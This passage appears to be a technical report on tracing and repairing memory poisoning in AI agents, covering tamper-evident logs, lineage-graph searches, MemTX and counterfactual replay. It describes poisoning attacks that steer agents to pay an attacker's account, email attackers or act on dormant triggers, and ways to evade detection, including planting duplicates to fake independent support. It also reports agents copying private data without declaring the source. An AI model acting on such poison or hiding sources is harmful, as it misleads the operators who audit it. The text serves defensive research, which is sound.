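The 90% reflects one failure in ten, at the final event. In their design each entry stores only its predecessor's hash, so no later hash can expose a change to the last entry. There were no false alarms. The middle columns overstate the protection, though. An attacker who recomputed the later hashes would have defeated the plain chain at every position, so the simulated attacker must have left them unchanged. The Merkle tree has the same weakness if the attacker can rebuild it and replace the stored root. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting that a log was cut short after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

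Most of the logging delay comes from the chain. The structured format alone took a median of 6.0 microseconds per event, and adding the chain raised that to 48.2. Merkle trees and publication barely changed the median.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of publishing roots by sending 100 transactions to a test network and measuring the computing charge for each. At their assumed fees, publishing the roots for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Larger batches cost less but leave more recent entries that an intruder could still change unnoticed. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of entries exposed. Batches of 10 reduce this to ten seconds but cost $22.95 on the cheaper network, while batches of 1,000 increase it to about 17 minutes and cost 23 cents.

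Few operators tracing a poisoned record will need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. Two companies that already trust the same auditor can use a timestamping service or a *transparency log*, a public list that only allows additions. A blockchain makes sense when the parties to a dispute have never agreed on a neutral third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't measure the alternatives, so their tests can't show how the costs compare. A published root is only a fingerprint of the log, so if the operator loses the log, the root can prove that it existed but can't show what it contained.

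### Signed messages between agents

In Du and Chen's system, Audita, cooperating agents and machines send every message to each other through a recorded channel. The sender signs each message, cites the earlier messages it acts on, and states the intended effect. Recipients sign receipts. The recorder seals batches of these records with a Merkle root, and every party to a possible dispute holds that root. A second layer uses the verified messages to score each participant's responsibility for an accident from 0 to 1.

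In a simulated robot facility, each signed message took only 393 bytes and a complete incident only 118 kilobytes. The analysis is more demanding because its running time roughly doubles with each additional candidate cause, from 0.02 seconds for two candidates to 0.92 for eight and 62.1 for fourteen. An agent run that draws on dozens of memory records could easily have more than fourteen candidates.

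Du and Chen inserted forged messages into the signed log and into a copy without signatures or seals. The analysis of the unsigned copy attributed responsibility to an innocent participant in all 450 attempts. Every forgery in the signed log failed verification, and the result didn't change. In another 450 cases, they deleted genuine messages. Audita flagged each deletion, identified who had written the missing message, and reported a range of possible responsibility that always contained the true value. An operator could likewise mark a run with missing entries as possibly exposed.

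Du and Chen's guarantee for deletions covers only batches that the recorder had already sealed, and all of it assumes that nobody steals a signing key. They simulated both sets of attacks and haven't yet tried the system on physical robots or production software.

### The IETF draft

Du and Chen cite the first version of Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, dated 29 March 2026, among earlier work on agent logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many Internet standards. A second version followed on 19 August and will expire on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif replaces it. The IETF lists the March version as an individual draft with no publication stream, so it had no standing as a standard. Its "Standards Track" label reflects Sharif's aim. In a notice on each draft, the IETF asks people to cite it only as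 work in progress.

The August version adds provisions relevant to the gaps above. In high-risk systems, the log writer must record the authorisation before certain actions, such as payments, and the result afterwards. The draft also recommends a log writer independent of the agent at higher levels of trust, and outside timestamps at the highest level.

The format still has gaps for tracing memory. It has seven types of entry, including tool calls, decisions and delegation, but none for reading or writing memory, though an operator could log memory operations as tool calls. The format also allows only hashes of inputs and outputs in the log, so an investigator who needed the account number in a payment would have to get it from a separate store. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the draft includes no evaluation. Other proposals are at an early stage. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation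 and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, for example, is a request for a meeting to discuss a draft charter.

### Erasing content from a chained log

A customer may have a right to have personal data erased, but removing an entry breaks the chain at that point. If the operator stores the text apart from the entries, the chain contains only the text's hash, and deleting the text leaves every link valid. Malicious text belongs in the separate store too, because an agent that helps to search the logs might otherwise read it and act on it.

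Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can give an auditor access to three events out of a thousand. Deleting an event's key does not erase the event, because the software derives that key from a batch key and can do so again while the batch key exists. The researchers say the operator must destroy or replace the batch key. By their own formula, however, the batch key comes from a master secret, and anyone holding that secret could compute it again. Deleting the encrypted text, including all backups, is safer.

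Sometimes the entry itself has to be deleted. Sharif's draft replaces it with a *tombstone*, which keeps the identifier, the time and the link to the previous entry, and adds the original entry's hash so that the next entry still has a hash to match. The tombstone shows that an entry was deleted. But nobody can recompute the original hash any more, so the chain no longer protects the time on the tombstone, and an attacker who controls the log could use a tombstone to remove an entry they want to hide. The operator should therefore have someone else sign each deletion.

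Sharif's claim that nobody can recover the data from a hash holds for a long document but not for short, predictable text. If an entry hashes only the last four digits of an account number, a computer can try all 10,000 possibilities in an instant. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents such guessing, as long as the operator erases the random value along with the text.

After the text of an entry is erased, an investigator can still establish that the entry existed and where it stood in the sequence. If a copy of the text turns up in a backup or a mailbox, its hash will show whether it matches the original, unless the operator has erased the random value. The hash cannot help find records that paraphrase the poison, because a paraphrase has a completely different hash. Without the text, it is also hard to judge whether a later payment resulted from the poison. Personal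 data may have to be erased quickly, but an operator can usually keep the malicious part in quarantine until the tracing is finished.

### An intact log can be incomplete, and it doesn't establish causes

If all the hashes and signatures are valid, the investigator knows that nobody has changed the covered entries since the recorder sealed them. How complete the log is depends on how much of the system the recorder covered. Du and Chen measured this effect by moving 31% of the coordination between participants off the recorded channel. The analysis then missed responsibility amounting to 0.157 on their scale, but in 1,200 trials it never assigned any participant too much. They list shared state as one such hidden channel, which includes a memory store that several agents read and write unless the operator routes its traffic through the recorder.

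Ojewale and colleagues say that their trails show the order of events but not whether one event led to another. Du and Chen's citations seem to go further, since a sender who cites a message declares that it acted because of that message. A signature proves only that the sender made this declaration, which is still a self-report.

Du and Chen showed that a transcript may not be enough to identify what caused an accident. They built two kinds of accident with identical messages. In one, either of two commands was enough to cause the harm, while in the other, a safety lock kept the second command from having any effect. Any method that read only the messages gave the same answer for both, so it got one of them wrong. They also simulated insiders with valid keys. Some of these insiders caused harm only when an innocent agent's message was present, which made that message a cause of the harm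 in a log where every signature was valid. Similarly, a dormant poisoned record can take effect only alongside a harmless one. Removing the harmless record then stops the bad behaviour but leaves the poison in memory.

The July payment would raise the same difficulty if the false account number appeared both in M-207 and in the invoice email the agent read during the run. Even a perfect log would not show whether the payment would have gone to the wrong account without M-207.

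## Tracing affected runs through recorded lineage

A log can help identify which runs to investigate even when it can't establish what caused their behavior. An agent that has worked for six months may have thousands of runs, most of which never read the poisoned record or anything derived from it. If the log lists what each run read and wrote, the operator can start at the poisoned record and trace everything it might have influenced.

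### The graph and the forward search

The *lineage graph* has a node for each run, file and output, and for each version of a memory record. A record, file or message has an arrow to every run whose context contained it, and a run has an arrow to everything it produced.

The operator wants everything downstream of the poison. If R is the set of roots, this is

Reach(R) = the roots, plus every node v to which a path of arrows leads from some root in R.

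A short procedure, the *forward search*, finds this set:

1. Put every root on a list of items to examine.
2. Take an item off the list. If it is a record or a file, look up every run whose context contained it. If it is a run, look up everything that the run wrote, sent or changed.
3. Add the results to the list, leaving out any item that has been on it before. For each new item, note the link that led to it.
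4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The search adds each item to the list only once, so it always ends, even if the agent keeps rereading its own notes. The saved links let the operator explain later why a run came under suspicion.

The search can be more precise if the log shows the order of steps within a run. Suppose an agent sent an email in its second step and retrieved the poisoned record in its sixth. The record can't have influenced the email, so the operator can leave the email out of the search.

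Order in time can rule out a link in this way, but it can't establish one. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Wang and colleagues who wrote the survey cited earlier) presents a lineage graph for agents that handle shopping, travel and customer support. The graph includes arrows from each step to the next, but the forward search ignores them because "occurring later is not evidence of contamination". If the search followed those arrows, it would reach everything after the first poisoned run, and the operator could just restore a backup instead.

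Their graph is more detailed than the one above. It splits each run into requests, memory reads, claims (conclusions the model outputs before planning), plans, tool calls, tool results, answers and changes to memory. These changes include deletions, so if a poisoned record leads the agent to delete a correct one, the search can reach the deletion step and the operator knows to restore the deleted record.

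In one test case, a summary correctly stated that a customer's refund window was 30 days, and a later update wrongly changed it to 45. The search from that update reached 21 nodes: five memory records, four memory reads, four claims, four answers, three memory writes and the update itself.

The search in that case began at the update step that produced the faulty record. Wang, Yu and colleagues start from the step that wrote a bad record if the log contains it, and from the record itself otherwise. An operator dealing with an attack may want to start further back, at the email or web page that carried the poison, because any other run that read it might have stored its own version.

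### An example with twelve runs

Suppose an accounts assistant's log contains twelve runs, and the operator discovers m7, a false note that supplier N has moved to an account ending in 0193. The attacker planted m7 before the log began, so it is the root.

| Run | What it read | What it produced | How the operator finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | m7 | m12, a summary of supplier details | looking up m7 |
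| 5 | m7 | an answer about office opening hours | looking up m7 |
| 8 | m12 | a payment file | following memory links |
| 9 | m12 and a ledger entry | a report on what the company owes N | following memory links |
| 11 | the payment file | an instruction to the bank | following files as well |
| 1, 2, 4, 6, 7, 10, 12 | nothing linked to m7 | various | no link leads there |

The retrieval logs show that runs 3 and 5 retrieved m7. Run 3 then wrote the false account number into m12, and runs 8 and 9 retrieved m12 but not m7, so following memory links finds four runs. Run 8 wrote a payment file, which run 11 read and passed to the bank, so following files as well finds five. An operator who stopped after looking up m7 would delete it, check only runs 3 and 5, and find no payment in either.

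Run 11, which moved the money, is the hardest to find because it retrieved no poisoned memory. Unless the software logs which files each run reads and writes, run 11 looks like a clean run that processed an ordinary file. The same could happen with a database row, a calendar entry or a support ticket, since an agent can write text to any of these and read it later.

If the operator had gone by time alone, they would have suspected all ten runs from run 3 onwards, five of which had no recorded connection to the poison.

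All five linked runs count as exposed, but m7 may not have influenced every one. Run 5 answered a question about opening hours, and a bare account number is unlikely to have changed that answer. The operator should still read the answer before clearing the run. If m7 had contained an instruction such as "add this link to every reply", it could have affected the answer even though the topic was unrelated.

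### When a claim also has a clean source

Run 9 is harder to judge. It reported to the accounts team, "We owe supplier N €4,200, payable to the account ending 0193," and cited m12 and an unpoisoned entry in the company ledger as evidence. The operator has to decide whether to withdraw the report.

Wang, Yu and colleagues propose an *independent-support test* for such cases. The test applies to each claim, plan, answer and memory change that the search has reached. Let F be the records the operator knows to be faulty, A₀ everything the forward search reached, and U the user's messages. A step v passes if

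there is at least one direct piece of evidence p for v such that p is not in F, A₀ or U.

They exclude user messages because a request starts a step rather than confirming it. They also don't count an item that has passed the test as support for another, since otherwise two affected claims that cite each other could both pass.

In run 9, m12 belongs to A₀ but the ledger entry does not, so the claim passes even though it contains a false account number that came from m12 alone. Passing would be the right result if the claim were only that the company owes €4,200, because the ledger shows that amount and the operator would gain nothing by withdrawing a correct statement.

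The researchers acknowledge this weakness and call the test "deliberately lenient". A claim passes if one unaffected source supports even part of it. In their example, a plan that sets both a destination and a budget survives because of a source that mentions only the destination. An operator could test the amount and the account number separately, which would keep the amount and reject the account number. This requires a log of which source supported each part of the claim.

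A source also counts as "clean" if nobody has flagged it. An attacker can exploit this by planting the same false account number in two unconnected records, because an operator who finds only one will see the other as independent support. One of the researchers' cases contains three poisoned records with the same wrong name for a button, stored as an observation, a derived fact and a short answer. Their method repaired the case when given all three. If only one had been identified, with no recorded links to the other two, the test could have counted those two as evidence.

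The test also checks only the inputs to a step, so it can miss an error made in the step itself. In the refund case, it classed the update that changed 30 days to 45 as independently supported because the summary the model had read was correct. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore always repeat the step that wrote a known faulty record, whatever the test result.

The rule is looser for memory records derived from earlier ones. Such a record passes if any chain of evidence behind it leads back to a trusted starting point, and here a user message does count. Almost anything an agent writes during a conversation can be traced to something the user asked, so m12 might pass just because the agent cited the request behind run 3. In the researchers' main benchmark, 141 of 143 derived records passed and none went into quarantine, probably partly because the rule is loose.

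Even when a record fails, it goes into quarantine only if it repeats a specific detail, such as a number, date or status term, that appears in the faulty record and in no clean one. A copy of "0193" meets that condition, but a paraphrase such as "use the supplier's new bank details" does not.

The quality of the links matters more than any of these rules. In this design, the model lists the identifiers of the evidence it used at each stage, and the software stores the list. These lists are self-reports and have the problems described earlier. If the model had used m12 in run 9 without citing it, the search would not have reached the claim.

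The operator could avoid relying on the model by treating everything in a run's context as a source of everything the run produced. But nearly every context contains some clean text, so nearly every claim would then have a clean source and pass the test. Links based on the context are therefore safest for the search, but the test is only useful with links based on the model's citations. A reasonable compromise is to search with the context links and use the citation links to decide which runs to check first. Passing the test shouldn't clear a payment, and for run 9 the operator would do better to call the supplier.

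### Uyar's proposition about recovered memory

The operator also has to clean the memory itself, and wants assurance that the result no longer depends on the poison. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* gives conditions under which this holds. The paper is self-published on the author's website and undated, though it cites work from 2026. It supports the claim with a one-paragraph proof sketch, which is short enough for a reader to check.

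Uyar considers an agent that can search and read text files but can't change anything outside its own memory. Each stored object, whether a memory entry or a running summary, lists its parents. Once the operator names the suspicious roots, the software revokes every stored object that descends from them, so the agent can no longer use those objects. The software then repeats only the memory writes that relied on revoked material, leaving that material out. If it can't clean the inputs of a write, it restores an earlier checkpoint and repeats everything that followed.

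The proposition says that the recovered memory is independent of the revoked roots if four assumptions hold:

- The software has recorded the complete lineage of all stored objects.
- The list of suspicious roots includes every true root, though it may include harmless items too.
- Influence passes from one session to another only through stored objects.
- Repeating a write with the same inputs always gives the same result.

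This is because any route by which a root could affect the future memory runs through stored objects (the third assumption), has every link recorded in the log (the first), and begins at a root on the list (the second). Revocation therefore breaks every such route. The repeated writes use only clean inputs, or replacements the software has built from them, so their results depend on nothing else (the fourth assumption). In the twelve-run example, the software would revoke m7 and m12 and repeat the write in run 3 without m7, which should give a summary without the false account number.

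The reasoning is sound, so the value of the proposition depends on whether a real system meets the assumptions.

Complete lineage is a demanding requirement because the log doesn't show when a link is missing. If the software never recorded m7 as a parent of m12, then m12 stays in memory. Uyar accepts that partial lineage would weaken or break the guarantee.

The assumption about roots leaves more room for error, at least when the operator lists too many. Adding a doubtful record only creates extra work, but if a root is omitted, everything that descends only from it survives. In Uyar's tests, the software received the right root in advance, usually a single malicious file read. An operator who has just found m7 may not know that the same email also produced another record under a different supplier's name.

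The third assumption is the least realistic for an agent that does office work. Uyar explicitly excludes hidden model state and the chat buffers that agent frameworks manage themselves. The payment file in the example would also break the assumption, unless the software tracked files as well as memory. Even if m7 and m12 were cleaned up perfectly, run 11 could still read the false account number from the file.

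A poisoned memory can also influence later runs through people. A clerk who reads the report from run 9 might copy the account number into the next request. User messages have no parents in Uyar's graph, so the number would appear as the user's own statement, with no link to m7.

Recorded lineage also doesn't capture actions the agent failed to take. If m7 led the agent to skip saving the supplier's correct account number, no stored object represents the missing record, so there is nothing to revoke. Repeating the writes that did take place won't recover the number, but restoring a checkpoint and repeating everything after it might.

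Language models generally don't meet the last assumption. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports drift of up to 2.2 percentage points in task success across repeated tests, even with the temperature at zero. This may be the least harmful of the four failures, though, because the result of a repeated write with no poisoned input can vary without bringing the poison back. The operator still loses the guarantee that the rebuilt memory matches what a clean agent would have stored, and the new summary may leave out a true fact or contain a new mistake.

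Even when all four assumptions hold, the proposition covers only future memory. Uyar excludes past outputs and effects outside the agent, so the proposition does not apply to the payment in run 11.

### MemTX and automatic repair of descendants

MemTX, described in the preprint by Li and colleagues, is software that sits between agents and a shared memory. It borrows the idea of a *transaction* from databases. An agent stages a record as a draft, and the software establishes it only after checking its evidence, dates, permissions and any conflict with existing records. Each record lists the records it came from, so retracting one can trigger a search for those derived from it.

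What happens to each descendant depends on its type:

- The software revokes beliefs permanently.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies, so that the agent can rebuild them from the sources that survive.
- It marks tool actions for compensation if they are reversible, and otherwise logs them as leaked effects that nobody can undo.

In the researchers' example, a support agent stores the belief that order 841 qualifies for a refund, based on a lookup that later proves wrong. Retracting the belief quarantines the customer's profile summary and flags any refund already paid as leaked. In the twelve-run example, MemTX would revoke m7, quarantine m12 and log the instruction to the bank if its records linked all three.

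MemTX doesn't check whether a belief has independent support, so if the agent had stored the claim from run 9 as a belief, MemTX would revoke it along with the correct €4,200. The method from Wang, Yu and colleagues may instead keep a false account number. With payments, losing a correct record that somebody can look up again usually does less harm than keeping a false one.

Li and colleagues define two *invariants*, rules that must hold in every state the software can reach. The first controls irreversible tool calls. Each transaction works from a snapshot of the records visible to it when it opened. A call may go ahead only if no draft outside that snapshot is still pending. For transactions in the highest risk class, the snapshot must also contain at least one record that has passed all the checks at that level, but the action need not rely on that record. A refund based on a false belief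 could satisfy this second condition if the snapshot contained an unrelated verified record, such as a delivery address. The tests with language models mostly used lower risk classes, where the second condition does not apply.

The second invariant, which matters more for tracing, requires that after any retraction, every descendant of the retracted record is inactive and every tool action among those descendants has an entry marking it as compensated or leaked. No established record can therefore have a revoked ancestor, however distant.

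The researchers checked these rules against the running program in two ways. They generated ten thousand random sequences of operations, covering all the risk classes and record types. They also checked every state the program could reach with up to four records, three simultaneous transactions and ten steps, using only two of the four risk classes and two of the six record types. Counting states that differed only by relabelling as the same, they found 5,530,160 states, none of which broke a rule.

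Within those limits, the result is as strong as a proof, and it applies to the actual code rather than a simplified model. The work also exposed a bug in which abandoning a transaction left some descendants unrepaired. But the exhaustive check does not cover a chain of five records, and the random sequences only sample the larger space. Li and colleagues describe the check as weaker than an unbounded proof.

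The check also assumes that the recorded links are correct, since it works out each record's ancestors from the fields stored with that record. If m12 doesn't list m7 as a parent, the checker finds no revoked ancestor for m12. MemTX would then revoke m7, leave m12 active and satisfy both invariants while the false account number remained in use. Checking more states would not catch this error, because it lies in what the agent declared.

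Li and colleagues saw agents fail to declare a source in their experiments. In one small group of test cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. All five language models failed every case, both with MemTX and with the eight comparison systems. When an agent declared the private record as a source, MemTX blocked the summary. GPT-5.5 copied the content without declaring the source, so MemTX had no link to inspect. These cases concern privacy, but MemTX would miss a sentence copied from a poisoned record in the same way.

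The repair also has limits outside memory. "Compensation" means only that the software logs an obligation to reverse the action, which somebody must still carry out. The developers also decide in advance which tools count as reversible, although a refund may be reversible only until it settles. When the researchers replaced the type-specific repairs with uniform revocation, the test scores hardly changed, so the main benefit of the types seems to be a better record of what happened.

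### What the older methods assumed

The forward search is much older than agent memory. Wang, Yu and colleagues don't claim that the graph search or the idea of undoing affected steps is new, and they credit research on databases and program analysis. One of their sources, *Provenance in Databases* (2009) by Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, distinguishes three kinds of provenance for a query result. *Why-provenance* identifies the rows that justify the result, *how-provenance* describes how the query combined them, and *where-provenance* identifies the place a value was copied from. In run 9, the ledger entry would be the why-provenance of the €4,200 the company owes, and m12 would be the where-provenance of the account number.

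A database could settle a case like run 9 exactly, because its query is a fixed rule for turning rows into results. It can remove the bad row and check whether the result still follows. The independent-support test is meant to give a similar answer without such a rule.

Ammann, Jajodia and Liu applied dependency tracing to databases after an attack. *Database Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (2021) explains that the traditional remedy was to restore a backup and re-execute every transaction except the malicious ones. This kept the database out of service and repeated work that the attack hadn't affected. Methods like Ammann, Jajodia and Liu's instead look for the transactions that depended on the malicious one, directly or indirectly, and repair only those. This is the same search described above, with transactions in place of runs and rows in place of memory records.

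Security researchers did the same for whole computers. BackTracker, a tool from 2003, logs how programs and files affect one another and works backwards from a suspicious file to the point where the intruder got in. Much like the forward search, it uses time to exclude links, because a program can't be affected by anything written to a file after the program last read it. King's thesis, *Analyzing Intrusions Using Operating System Level Information Flow*, adds forward tracking and covers attacks that span several computers.

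*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system for desktops and servers that also repairs the damage. Retro first undoes the direct effects of the attacker's action, then re-executes the legitimate actions that the attack influenced. Uyar's method follows much the same plan, with memory writes in place of a computer's actions.

These older systems had to guess as well. BackTracker observes programs from the outside, so once a program has read a bad file, the tool has to treat the whole program as possibly affected. An engineer can often narrow the guess by inspecting the program and showing that a certain input never reaches a certain output. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, where any text in the context may affect any part of the output, even if the text is about an unrelated subject.

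To miss nothing, an operator therefore has to treat everything an exposed run produced after reading the poison as possibly derived from it, and every later run that reads any of that output as exposed. The resulting list may stay short on an agent like OpenClaw, but on one like Hermes, the graph will soon narrow the search little more than filtering by date would. To shorten the list, the operator has to trust the model's own citations or test individual runs, for instance through counterfactual replay.

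## Experiments on attributing outputs without complete lineage

If the log has gaps, or if the forward search flags nearly every run, an operator can still take a single run and test whether the suspect records changed its output. The quantity to estimate is a difference between two probabilities. For a set of memory records S and a harmful result, such as a payment to the account ending in 0193,

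influence of S = P(harmful result with S in memory) − P(harmful result with S removed),

with everything else about the run unchanged. If the agent pays the wrong account in 90% of attempts with the records and 10% without them, their influence is 0.8. An influence of zero means only that the records didn't affect this particular result.

The number depends on both the record and the task. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong gave GPT-4.1 a poisoned example of earlier work in twelve task settings, 30 times each. The memory search returned the example every time, usually as the top result. When the task was to follow up on a meeting, the agent addressed an email to the attacker in all 60 runs. It did so in 18 of 60 runs for expense budgets and in none for compliance reports. An operator therefore can't apply one run's result to another.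 To settle a case like run 5 in the twelve-run example, which answered a question about opening hours, the operator would have to replay that run.

### How counterfactual replay works

For the July payment, an operator would proceed like this:

1. Decide what counts as the harmful result, here a payment call that names the account ending in 0193.
2. Restore the model version, prompt, settings, memory snapshot and tool results from the run record, in a copy of the system that can't reach the bank or the live memory.
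3. Run the task several times with the memory unchanged and count the harmful results.
4. Take out the suspect records and run the task the same number of times.
5. Compare the two rates.

The first step is easy for an account number but harder for text. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that makes reporting agents include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules forbid. The attack's success rate was 19.5% when measured by a text search for the forbidden fields and 87.7% when judged by a language model, because many reports conveyed the identifier without using the field's name. An operator relying on the text search would have missed most of the harm in both arms of the comparison.

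Step 3 is needed because if the wrong payment never recurs with M-207 in place, a clean result without M-207 doesn't show that M-207 caused the payment. The operator should alternate between runs with and without M-207 rather than finish one set first, in case the model service changes partway through.

For step 4, the operator can remove the record from the logged context, which isolates the effect of that text, or delete it from the snapshot and let the memory system search again. In the second case, another record may take its place, as it might have done in the original run. Both methods change the prompt, and any change to a prompt can alter a model's answer. The operator can run a third set with an unrelated record removed instead to estimate how much of the difference comes simply from changing the prompt.

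### How many replays it takes

Let p be the rate of harmful results with the records, q the rate without them, and m the average of the two. A standard approximation for the number of replays in each arm is

n = [1.96·√(2m(1−m)) + 0.84·√(p(1−p) + q(1−q))]² ÷ (p − q)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the given size. For 30% against 15%, m is 0.225 and the two terms in the bracket are about 1.16 and 0.49. The square of their sum is 2.71, and dividing that by 0.15² gives about 120.

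| Harmful with the records | Harmful without them | Replays per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | about 5 |
| 90% | 60% | about 32 |
| 30% | 15% | about 120 |
| 10% | 5% | about 435 |

The approximation is loose for very small samples. Fisher's exact test is better suited to them and needs seven replays per arm for the first row. Even so, it takes few replays to confirm an attack that nearly always works and whose outcome almost never occurs without the poisoned record, but many to confirm the effect of a record that only slightly changes the odds of a decision. An operator with 40 exposed runs and an effect like the one in the third row would need 9,600 replays, each a full run of the agent.

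A few clean replays don't show that a run was unaffected by the poison either. If an operator repeats a task ten times with the poison in place and sees no harmful result, the true rate of harmful results could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

Even a precise estimate can't show whether the record caused the 13 July payment. At rates of 30% with the record and 15% without it, about half of the harmful results would have occurred anyway, and more replays can't show which half the payment belongs to. The operator can say that the record doubled the risk, which is reason enough to treat a payment as influenced, but a lawyer working out who owes the supplier €4,200 might need stronger evidence.

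### Copies and descendants

Suppose the false account number sits in two memory records and either one is enough to mislead the agent. The rates might look like this:

| Records removed | Wrong payments |
|---|---|
| Neither | 90% |
| The first | 90% |
| The second | 90% |
| Both | 10% |

An operator who tested the two records one at a time would measure zero influence for each and clear both. More replays wouldn't help, because the single-record estimates are correct but don't measure the records' combined influence.

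A root and its descendants are often related in this way. After the July payment, the agent wrote M-231, "N uses account 0193". If it retrieved both M-231 and the root, M-207, before paying the August invoice, removing M-207 alone would leave the false number in the context. The operator should remove the root together with every derived record that the forward search has found. Where lineage is incomplete, it makes sense to also remove any other record that mentions the same account. Deleting a whole summary could change the output by removing true details that the task needs, such as a delivery address. Replacing the summary with a version that lacks only the poisoned detail gives a fairer comparison.

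Attackers can also split a false claim into pieces that do nothing alone. Gao and colleagues, in their benchmark MemPoison, give the example of three separate remarks: a company has two deployment environments, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address, which belongs to the attacker. If the agent needs every piece, removing any one of them stops the harm. To tell such cases apart, Gao and colleagues compare single removals with a joint removal:

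interaction = effect of removing A + effect of removing B − effect of removing both.

With the rates above, the formula gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8 for two pieces that are both necessary and 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 for two copies that are each sufficient. A positive value suggests that the pieces work together, and a negative value suggests that they are duplicates. Gao and colleagues applied the formula to a score for how closely an answer matches the attacker's target, rather than to probabilities, and found an average of 0.18 for split attacks.

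An operator who already knows the root of the poisoning seldom needs to test every combination of suspect records, which would be impractical because even ten records have 1,023 non-empty subsets. To find out whether the poisoned records together changed an output, the operator can compare replays that include all of them with replays that include none. Measuring how much each record contributed matters mainly to someone who wants to keep some of them.

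### When the original conditions are gone

Replay requires the operator to recreate the run, and the model is often the first part to become unavailable. Providers retire versions and change the service without changing the model's name. In one uninterrupted series of 324 GPT-4.1 sessions at temperature zero, Leong logged three different configuration fingerprints from the provider under the same model name. In another test, the false alarm rate in one setting differed by a factor of about 44 between two dates. The agents had also finished the task far more often on one date than on the other. Leong couldn't determine whether the model had changed, because neither set of logs recorded the model version.

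A replay on a newer model shows whether the record influences that model, which helps to decide how dangerous the record is today but is weak evidence about a payment in July. Ahad and colleagues measured the influence of the same 65 poisoned documents on five models. The averages ranged from 0.51 for Mistral-7B to 0.69 for gpt-oss-20b. The documents affected all five models substantially, so a large effect on one model makes an effect on another at least plausible. If the effect is small, the change of model could easily account for the whole difference.

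Saved tool results can stand in for websites that have since changed, as long as the agent repeats the same steps. Without the poisoned record, the agent may open a page it didn't visit in the original run, for which there is no saved result. The operator can fetch the current page and note the substitution, or stop the replay there and count only what the agent did before that point. Replays with and without the poisoned record need the same treatment, or the saved pages would favour the original outcome.

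Some tools can't safely run again. A replay must not pay the supplier 240 times, for example. The payment usually doesn't need to go through, because the agent's attempted call already shows its decision. The operator can intercept the call, log the account number and end the replay. If later steps matter, a substitute can return the original bank receipt, but only when the new call matches the old one. If the agent tried to pay the right account and got back a receipt for account 0193, the false number would re-enter the run.

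### Removal tests with a known root

MemPoison comes closest to the situation of an operator who has found the poison and wants to know what it did. For each of its 1,227 cases, Gao and colleagues log what the memory system admitted, which records it retrieved for a later task and what the model answered. They then rerun the task without the planted records in the retrieved set, keeping the other inputs the same. Each case falls into one of four groups: the defences blocked the poison, memory stored it but didn't return it, the agent retrieved it without effect, or it caused the bad answer. Only the rerun can distinguish the last two groups.

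With defences that screen memory writes, a single openly false record caused bad answers in 25.8% of cases. For attacks split into pieces, the main obstacle was retrieval. In 38.6% of cases, the system had stored the pieces but did not return them all. When it did return them all, they caused the bad answer 83.6% of the time. An operator should therefore check whether a run retrieved all the pieces, not just one.

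In the third type of attack, the poisoned record lies dormant until a certain task comes up. For example, the record might be a rule to send a copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address. These attacks caused bad answers in 47.2% of cases. Removing such a record made much less difference in ordinary contexts than in the triggering one. This result is the best experimental reason to replay the actual past task. An operator who instead asked the agent a few test questions about finance, with and without the record, might find no influence and wrongly clear the month-end reports.

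Removing the poison turned bad answers into clean ones in 95.7% of cases for single-record attacks, 88.9% for split attacks and 92.2% for dormant attacks. Even agents with no poison in memory gave the clean answer only 94.4% of the time, so the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that some poison remained. Some bad answers would also turn clean on a second attempt with the poison still in place, because the model's output varies, so the fair comparison is with an unchanged rerun. Gao and colleagues repeated their tests five times, which is enough for averages over hundreds of cases but would be too few to judge most individual cases.

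### From a bad output back to a record

Much of the research works in the opposite direction, from an output that somebody has recognised as harmful back to the memory record behind it. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals. The first comes from replay. For each harmful event, the software removes one retrieved record at a time, reruns the task and checks whether the harm disappears. The second comes from a graph of the whole memory store, in which a record scores highly if it contradicts others on a similar subject. A smaller language model trained to recognise contradictions detects these conflicts. The software puts the two scores on a common scale, adds them with weights of 0.6 for replay and 0.4 for contradiction, and removes the highest-ranked records.

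Tan and colleagues tested it on MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user uses only conversation to get an agent to store harmful examples. In the question-answering version, the word "food" in a question made the agent shift its answer to a wrong letter. In what they call the reasoning-agent setting, an agent sent to buy a toothbrush in a simulated web shop bought a DenTek product that the attacker had chosen.

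| GPT-4o: attack success | Question answering | Reasoning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| After deleting random records | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| After using replay alone | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| After using the contradiction graph alone | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| After using both | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every method removed the same number of records, so the random deletions serve as the control a replay study needs. They show that the improvement didn't come from having fewer records in memory.

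Results at other weightings make the drop to zero look less reliable. With a weight of 0.8 on replay instead of 0.6, attacks still succeeded in 29% and 31% of cases, and with 0.4, in 34% and 36%. The drop to zero may therefore partly reflect tuning to these two attacks. The paper also gives two different results for the DeepSeek model in question answering with the same share of poison, 10% in one table and 0% in another.

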